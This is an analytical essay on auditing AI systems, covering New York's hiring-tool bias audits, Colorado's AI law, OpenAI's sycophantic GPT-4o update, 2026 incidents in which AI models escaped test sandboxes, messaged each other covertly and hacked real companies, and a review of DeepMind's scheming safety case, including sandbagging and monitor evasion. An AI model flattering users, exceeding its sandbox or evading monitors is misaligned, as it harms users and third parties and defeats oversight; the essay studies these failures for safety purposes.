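New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use hiring software to have an independent auditor compare its results for different groups, and to publish the figures. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. According to Wright and colleagues (2024) in *Null Compliance*, New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems.

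### What employers must do

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for jobs or promotions in the city. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software counts as such a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

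An employer may not use a tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Auditors normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants, and may pool records from several employers. If there are too few records, they may use test data instead. An audit based on historical data is an outcome audit, while one based on test data is more like a performance test before release.

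The statute allows auditors to examine more than group results, but the rule requires them only to calculate those results. The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. The summary must also state how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

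### Calculating the impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate for any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 12 of 50 in another. The rates are 30 per cent and 24 per cent, so the second group's ratio is:

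0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80

This is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although it might breach other anti-discrimination laws.

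The ratio is very uncertain with so few applicants. Statisticians usually calculate its margin of error from the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √(1/12 − 1/50 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.274

95% range = 0.80 × e^(±1.96 × 0.274) ≈ 0.47 to 1.37

The tool might therefore select the second group at less than half the rate of the first, or at a higher rate. Selecting one more applicant from the smaller group would raise the ratio to 0.87, and selecting one fewer would lower it to 0.73. Even if the tool's true selection rate were 30 per cent for both groups, the smaller group's ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance about one time in five. Ten times as many applicants would narrow the range to 0.68–0.95. That would be good evidence that the tool selects the second group at a lower rate, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.80.

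The rule does not require auditors to publish such a range, and one of its worked examples shows why they should. In the example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor divides them into 14 groups by sex, race and ethnicity. One group has only four men. Three of them score above the median, and this 75 per cent rate ties for the highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the top rate would have been 100 per cent and almost every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. The rule lets auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but this exception does not cover the four men, who make up 2.4 per cent.

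### What the ratio cannot show

The impact ratio does not show whether a tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to one in a large sample, even though it ignored their ability. A low ratio can also have a legitimate cause, such as when a delivery company needs drivers and a smaller share of applicants in one group have a licence. One comment on the draft rule in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit based solely on impact ratios treats any difference between groups as bias.

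People who never applied do not appear in the ratio either. The city says the law does not apply when an employer uses software to search a database of CVs and decide whom to invite. In *Applied and Filtered*, for example, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency using about 497,000 records that paired candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. None of the candidates was 55 or older, although people of that age made up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's labour force. A group with no candidates has no selection rate, so the ratio could not have revealed this gap.

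Some applicants do not state their sex or race, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83 per cent of them, sex or race was missing for some applicants. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 25 more people, all from the smaller group but recorded as unknown. That group's true ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all (12 selected out of 75) and 1.64 if it selected them all (37 out of 75).

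Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, where everyone with missing data belonged to the same group, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this case is unlikely. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of sex and race as the others.

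Pooled data can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose ten employers each use a tool on 100 men and 100 women. The tool selects 50 men at every employer and 50 women at nine of them, but only 30 women at the tenth. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.96 in the pooled data but 0.60 at the tenth employer. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

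For tools that give scores, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but many employers use a higher cutoff. If 54 of 100 men and 46 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.85. But the employer might interview only the top 20 scorers, and if those are 12 men and eight women, the ratio for interviews is 0.67.

The tool may also have changed since the data were collected. The rule requires a new audit each year but does not separately require one when the vendor changes the model. If the vendor installs a faulty update a month after the audit, the employer may not have to commission another audit for 11 months. Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits from 2024 appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audit. Without version numbers, they struggled to tell whether a tool had changed between audits.

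### A search of 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the use of a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

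The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether the audit's absence is lawful. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer that gives interviews more weight than the software's score would not need an audit, even if another employer using the same software did.

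Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. But employers have a reason to publish only favourable results, since a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs more than the city's fines. In *Auditing Work*, a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), auditors reported that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some people in the industry also said that many of the available tools, and perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule.

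Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits in their larger sample. This result is closer to the earlier study's than it looks, because the earlier study counted individual ratios rather than audits. Each of its reports had about 30 ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of the reports would contain at least one ratio that low. A single low ratio in a long table is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, especially if the group is small.

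### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. It found the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to its 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible.

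City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The city officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI, a consultancy that performs these audits. Therefore, neither review shows how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

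The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is not very reassuring, because few rejected applicants know enough to complain and most of the test complaints were misrouted. The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to research why it received so few.

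### Failures of measurement, timing, scope and enforcement

Critics of Local Law 144 sometimes treat its poor results as a verdict on outcome audits, but many of its problems have other causes:

| Problem | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios are uncertain for small groups | Outcome measurement | Publish a range with each ratio |
| Ratios do not show whether a tool predicts job performance | Outcome measurement | Require a separate study of the tool's accuracy |
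| A model can change soon after its audit | Annual timing | Repeat the audit after each major change |
| Employers can decide that their tool is not covered | Scope | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| Audits need not cover age or disability | Scope | Add those groups |
| Nobody can tell which audits are missing | Scope and enforcement | Require employers to register tools and file audits with the city |
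| Complaints do not reach the right department | Enforcement | Train helpline staff and look for violations proactively |

The scope and enforcement problems could have made a process-based law fail just as easily. If the city had asked for a description of each tool's design and testing, employers could still have decided that their tools were exempt, and officials could have missed faults in the documents.

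### The case for measuring results

Selection rates measure what happened to applicants, so a company cannot improve them just by writing a better policy on fair hiring. Auditors can also calculate the rates without understanding how the software works. In Barcelona, the vendor did not reveal how its platform matched and ranked candidates, but the agency's records still showed unequal results.

The Barcelona audit also shows that an outcome audit can find more when it looks beyond averages. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but in mid-salary jobs women's ratio for reaching the shortlist was 0.786. The overall gap between men and women at that stage narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of a single year would have been misleading about the others. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm sells audits, has an interest in showing that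 simpler checks are inadequate, but these figures support the point.

The records lacked the evidence about process needed to explain the gaps. Agency staff did not record their search terms or their reasons for choosing candidates, and the agency did not systematically track what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer.

Audit results are hard to fake only if they come from real use of the software. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose test data were scores from a random-number generator, and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such an audit may formally satisfy the law as easily as a policy document could.

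Wright and colleagues see some value in the law despite its faults, because it makes employers measure results and discuss whether they need the tools. One company told them it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in New York City. They argue that the law should be judged by whether it reduces discrimination, and that null compliance prevents anyone from knowing whether it does.

### Colorado's prior assessments

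Colorado took a more process-based approach in its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205. A company using AI for important decisions such as hiring would have had to assess the risk of discrimination every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, its data and the company's plans for monitoring it.

This would have addressed some of the gaps in New York's law. An employer writing about a tool's purpose has to consider whether the tool suits the job, and a vendor's update could have triggered a new assessment. But a company could have written its own assessment, and Michael Brooks raised that objection to safety cases for driverless cars. The assessment would have been more convincing if it could be checked against real selection rates.

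Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it with SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes, which brings Colorado closer to New York's approach. The European Union's rules for hiring systems, due to apply from December 2027, include risk management and monitoring after release.

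Colorado's attorney general published revised draft rules in October and plans to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise does not bind the state. The Chamber wants companies to have at least a year to comply after the rules are final. Colorado therefore has no record yet to compare with New York's, and it never tried its original plan for prior assessments.

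## Two incidents at AI companies: a chatbot update and security tests

New York's law requires an audit of hiring software only once a year, but a company that runs a chatbot can test every version before release and see within hours how people use it. OpenAI did both in April 2025 and still released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged bad decisions. In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI models had broken into real companies' computers, or tried to, during security tests that were themselves checks before release.

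### An update that users liked

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two accounts of the incident.

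The fault was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT to praise them for going hungry, which it did.

The detection delay was about three days, far shorter than in most of the earlier cases. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 had acted on harmful encouragement, that would have been 5,000 people.

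OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests measured the model's maths, coding, conversation and personality.
- Experts on the staff spent time talking to it.
- Safety tests looked mainly for help the model might give to malicious users, and also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide.
- A small number of users tried it, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

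The automated tests generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its researchers were already studying related problems.

### How approval can rise while answers get worse

During this kind of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

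Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer explains the risks, and a flattering one praises the user's courage. The main signal gives the frank answer 0.8 out of 1 and the flattering answer 0.5. Half of users would give the frank answer a thumbs-up, but 90 per cent would approve of the flattering one. Engineers are considering two changes, each of which would move a quarter of the total weight from the main signal to user approval:

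| Weights used in training | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After either change (75% main signal, 25% approval) | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| After both changes (50% each) | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training still favours the frank answer if only one of the changes is made, but it favours flattery if both are. Testing each change separately would therefore not reveal the problem.

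A trial with real users would not expose the problem, because it would measure user approval, which training had just rewarded. Approval of answers to such questions would rise from 50 to 90 per cent, and the trial would look like a success. The rise would show that training had worked, but not that the advice was good.

Users also rate an answer within seconds, while the restaurant may take a year to fail. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction should be a better measure, but it takes longer to collect, so a company that updates its model every few months may have to decide on an update without it.

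### The testers' doubts

OpenAI had to choose between favourable figures and a few experts' unease. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The choice was harder than it now looks. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development, that a company may check hundreds of signals before a release, and that relying on people's impressions feels risky. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers sense something wrong with 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so fewer than a third of their objections would be right.

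That would be a good reason to delay an update for a few days, though not to cancel it. The experts were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Still, staff already knew sycophancy was a risk, and a few dozen test questions written as if by users with bad plans would have had a good chance of exposing it. As with hazard H73 on the Nimrod, people had identified the danger but had not finished assessing it.

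### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, would be able to block a release even when user trials looked good and nobody could measure the problem exactly.
- The release process would include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
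- OpenAI would improve its automated tests and user trials.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is public evidence for the second promise. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing, included results for sycophancy. The first promise is probably the most important, but outsiders will find it much harder to verify. They cannot tell from a published score whether a bad one would have stopped the release, and they rarely hear about a model that a company decides to hold back.

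### Security tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack to learn what safeguards it needs. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that would block hacking, to measure everything the model can do. They rely on a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the model away from real systems, to protect other people.

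In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed timeline. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's fuller assessment on 9 September added a fourth incident.

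Meta confirmed a similar intrusion by one of its models, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted on his blog. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a different kind of case in its *Incident Report*, in which it had deliberately given the models internet access.

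| Organisation | When it happened | When and how it came to light | Earlier check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Late May to 19 July | Staff saw signs in late May; a security alert led to the full picture on 19 and 20 July | Monitors that OpenAI already used on other work |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | A review of test records found them on 24 July | Testing the sandbox for internet access |
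| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Staff found it in August while gathering records for an outside review | The same, plus testing the command for abandoning a task |
| Google | May | Google confirmed it in September | Probably testing the sandbox for internet access |
| Meta | By early August | Meta confirmed it on 5 August | Testing the sandbox for internet access |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | A security alert flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July | Monitoring designed for the tests |

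The damage varied. One Claude model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data and deleted a user account. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's model had changed the other company's internal systems. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a volunteer maintainer of a software project recognised malicious code and rejected it.

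### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In May some of them began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed both in late May.

On 4 July the service crashed because the models were using it so heavily. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one of the routes the models had used and rebuilt the service. But the managers responsible did not know about the messages or understand their significance, so they treated the event as a narrower security problem and allowed testing to resume. By 8 July the models had restored their message board and their internet access, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

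Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. Hugging Face therefore recognised the harm before OpenAI knew its models had caused it.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation to detect the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred.

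The late-May signs are also clearer in hindsight. Few people would have predicted from a message on a software server that models would attack another company. But the unauthorised internet access was itself a near miss, and it justified stopping the tests whatever the models did next.

### An open connection

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. The company told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left a connection open without either company knowing. Irregular also ran the tests in the Meta and Google cases, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the firm. A good check at Irregular might therefore have prevented intrusions by all three developers' models.

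Before the exercise starts, an engineer can do a simple check by trying to load a public web page from inside the sandbox, and cancel the test if the page appears. The engineer has to try every machine and every route, since one machine may be sealed off while another is connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that careful validation of this kind would have helped.

At the time, Anthropic was running a company-wide security effort that it had begun in April, and it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work did not cover tests of its models, especially those run by other firms. Models were running with fewer safeguards than usual in these tests.

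Anthropic also held the evidence for months without knowing it. The first review covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them involved intrusions. Before the incidents, the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of such records. If it had picked 1 per cent of the runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6%

With a 10 per cent sample, the chance would have been 47 per cent. Once Anthropic searched all the records for signs of internet access, it found the three incidents in a day. The search was this quick partly because staff knew from OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier what to look for.

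Neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed the intrusion, so an audit based on complaints would have found nothing.

The first review was also incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant records missed a set that included the January incident. Staff found that set while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious. The result is reassuring, but Claude did the closer examination and could share blind spots with the models it was checking.

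### Limits of an isolation check

A check for open connections would not have stopped OpenAI's models. The company had tested its sandbox, and the models got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Finding those flaws first would have required a skilled attacker to probe the sandbox for as long as the models did.

The check would have been irrelevant at AISI, which had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools. The institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. The judgement may well have been right at first, but AISI kept relying on it after conditions had changed, as happened with the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity within three days, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. By then, models had taken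 actions outside the limits of the test in 10 of the 122 runs.

It would also be useful to check whether the exercise has a solution. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It issued a command to abandon the task, but a fault in the testing software blocked it. The model tried to quit seven more times before the session ended, and between attempts it broke into an outside party's systems. In the test involved at OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the models' message board.

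AISI found that models sometimes exceeded the limits set for them even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks do not explain every case.

Clearer instructions might also have helped. Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the record in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model took some action against the company in about 69 per cent of the replays. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The original prompt set no limits on where Claude could look and included a false statement that there was no internet access.

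Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every test, confirm that the task can be solved, state the limits as instructions and monitor each run as it happens. These requirements would probably have prevented its own four incidents. They are a small burden compared with the harm, and at least the first two did not require predicting how the models would behave.

### What only the incidents revealed

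The models' behavior was much harder to foresee. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had written in its reasoning that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. By September the company had concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It regretted relying on what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

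Experiments on the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, supported the new view. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behavior barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An investigation that ended in July would have led to a fix for the connection but missed this behavior.

Anthropic's audits before release had not shown how severe the problem was. They had never included a security exercise that mixed real and simulated features and had no permitted solution. The company has since built one. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates roughly indicate relative risk but do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the test is designed to provoke misconduct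 and the models are right when they conclude that it is simulated.

Anthropic had faced a choice like OpenAI's in April 2025. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to respect limits and accept failure, and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but within the variation Anthropic had seen before, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Here the faint sign of a problem was in the formal tests and people's impressions were favourable, the reverse of the GPT-4o case. Anthropic would have made the same decision under a rule that experts' impressions should always outweigh test scores.

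The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, run on the Mythos 5 record, flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning made the activity look like a harmless simulation. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Before the incident, engineers had good reason to think that more information would make a monitor more accurate.

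Anthropic's new monitors, which can stop a run in progress, reliably catch the behaviour in all these records. But the company built them after studying the incidents, so this result is weak evidence of how they would handle new kinds of misconduct.

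## Google DeepMind's safety case and its outside review

A company that tests an AI model still has to explain why the results mean the model is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind published such an explanation in May 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

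In April 2026, Stephen Barrett and five other outside reviewers published a detailed criticism, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and its tests, then tried to refute the argument. The closest earlier work they knew of was the evaluator METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### An argument from inability

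It is very hard to prove that a model has no unwanted aims. DeepMind avoided the problem by arguing that Gemini lacked the ability to do severe harm even if its aims were bad. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a model with bad aims would need both stealth and situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one of them.

Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. DeepMind argued that a model would need as much of it as the most skilled people have to be dangerous. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about one's own circumstances, and DeepMind thought a basic level would be enough to make a model dangerous.

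If both parts are true, the conclusion follows. For the first part, DeepMind reasoned that companies' ordinary oversight of their employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. A model under equally strong oversight would therefore have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. DeepMind supported the second part with tests.

The model would need both stealth and awareness, so the argument can still hold if the tests are wrong about one of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests wrongly show that the model lacks stealth, and the same chance for awareness. If the errors are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent. But a model could hide both abilities by deliberately doing badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If there is a 5 per cent chance of that, the chance that both results are wrong is at least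 5 per cent.

### What the tests found

In the stealth tests, the model had to pursue a devious goal without arousing suspicion. In one test, it worked in customer support and could resolve more requests by breaking company rules, but it failed if an overseer caught it. The awareness tests measured whether the model could recognise and change the limits on what it could do. For example, it might have to turn off a swear-word filter to write an angry email.

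DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the results:

| Ability | Tests solved | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 2 of 5 | About 44% and 35% on two tests, similar to people's results; low on the other three |
| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 | No success in 50 attempts on eight tests; 42% on the best one |

DeepMind concluded that Gemini was not capable enough to significantly undermine human control. The model often failed to reason through its situation and find a credible strategy, and it sometimes struggled with long plans.

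Fifty failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 6 per cent, by the 3/*N* rule used earlier for driverless cars. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time would have about a 36 per cent chance of failing all 50 attempts. If it had 1,000 similar opportunities a day in real use, it would succeed about 20 times.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that review co-author Robin Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. It divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt.

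A defeater can contradict a claim or show that the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose a company claims that nobody can pick its lock, because ten locksmiths tried and failed. A video of someone picking the lock would contradict the claim. If the locksmiths turned out to have had no tools, the lock might still be secure, but their failure would no longer be evidence of it. Under Assurance 2.0, a case is complete when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

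Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, a total of about four months' work for one person. They took these steps:

1. They studied safety cases and the method, since some of them had never worked on a safety case.
2. Each reviewer read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down concerns.
3. The team examined what the case covered and which decision it supported, and checked the logic of every step.
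4. They drew up a model of the whole system, including the AI model's tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors.
5. They brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm and developed four of them in detail.
6. They weighed the test results, read the research that DeepMind cited and searched for counter-examples.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

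To counter confirmation bias, the outside reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Nancy Leveson recommends. Their review lists 20 defeaters, or doubts about the safety case. DeepMind deserves credit for having already identified ten of them, but it left those ten unresolved. It said they were important and that it still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

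The team already saw many of the main problems at the second step, when it combined its first impressions. A company in a hurry could therefore get much of the benefit of a review in a few days, as long as it asked several people with different expertise.

### Undefined harm, an undefined system and a vague time limit

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case. In another paper, it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a more precise definition, so they used a single incident that causes more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties, or losses above $1 billion.

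The reviewers also could not tell which system the case covered. An AI model works with other software that gives it instructions, stores its notes, lets it use tools and monitors what it does. The reviewers divided this system into 11 components, and DeepMind mainly tested one of them, the language model itself. A model that shows little awareness of its circumstances in a short test might show much more after weeks in a system that keeps a memory of earlier work.

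The setting was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by Google's approximately 185,000 employees. Khlaaf (2023) had argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can properly assess the risks of general-purpose models without defining the conditions in which they are meant to work, as makers of driverless cars do. The same model needs very different safety evidence for drafting meeting notes than for changing the code of Google's search engine.

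DeepMind expected the case to hold for Gemini's immediate successors over about four months, but it set no measurable conditions for when the case would expire. The reviewers thought this especially risky because developers are working to improve planning and awareness, which make a model more useful but also weaken the argument that it is safe because of what it cannot do.

Outside review may be too slow for such short periods. This review took three months and appeared almost a year after the safety case, by which time Google had released Gemini 3 Pro.

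### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It labelled the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They gave two main counter-examples:

- On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. Within 45 minutes its system had sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million.
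- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to the UK alone at up to £2.3 billion.

In both cases, staff changed an important system without needing to hide anything, and the company's ordinary controls failed to stop the change.

Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure probably met that threshold. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm. Even so, if a disastrous change can pass through a company's controls by accident, someone who submitted the same change on purpose would not need exceptional stealth. A defender of the case could reply that a saboteur would still have to find such a change and get it approved, which is harder than making a mistake.

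The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed unauthorised positions. This is a closer parallel because the trader hid the positions deliberately, although he may have been unusually skilled at hiding them.

A single clear counter-example refutes a claim that something cannot happen. DeepMind can therefore no longer assume that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled people to cause such a disaster, though this does not show that Gemini could have caused one. The stealth results then look less reassuring, because Gemini did about as well as people on two of the five tests.

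The reviewers also described accidents in which a model would need neither ability. In one, an employee runs a test in a sandbox that is mistakenly connected to the internet. Something similar seems to have happened in Gemini's intrusions of May 2026, a month after the review appeared. As far as is known, the damage was far below the reviewers' threshold, and DeepMind's argument was about scheming rather than accidents. But DeepMind's main claim, as worded in its diagram, did not mention scheming and was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned".

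### How much the failed tests prove

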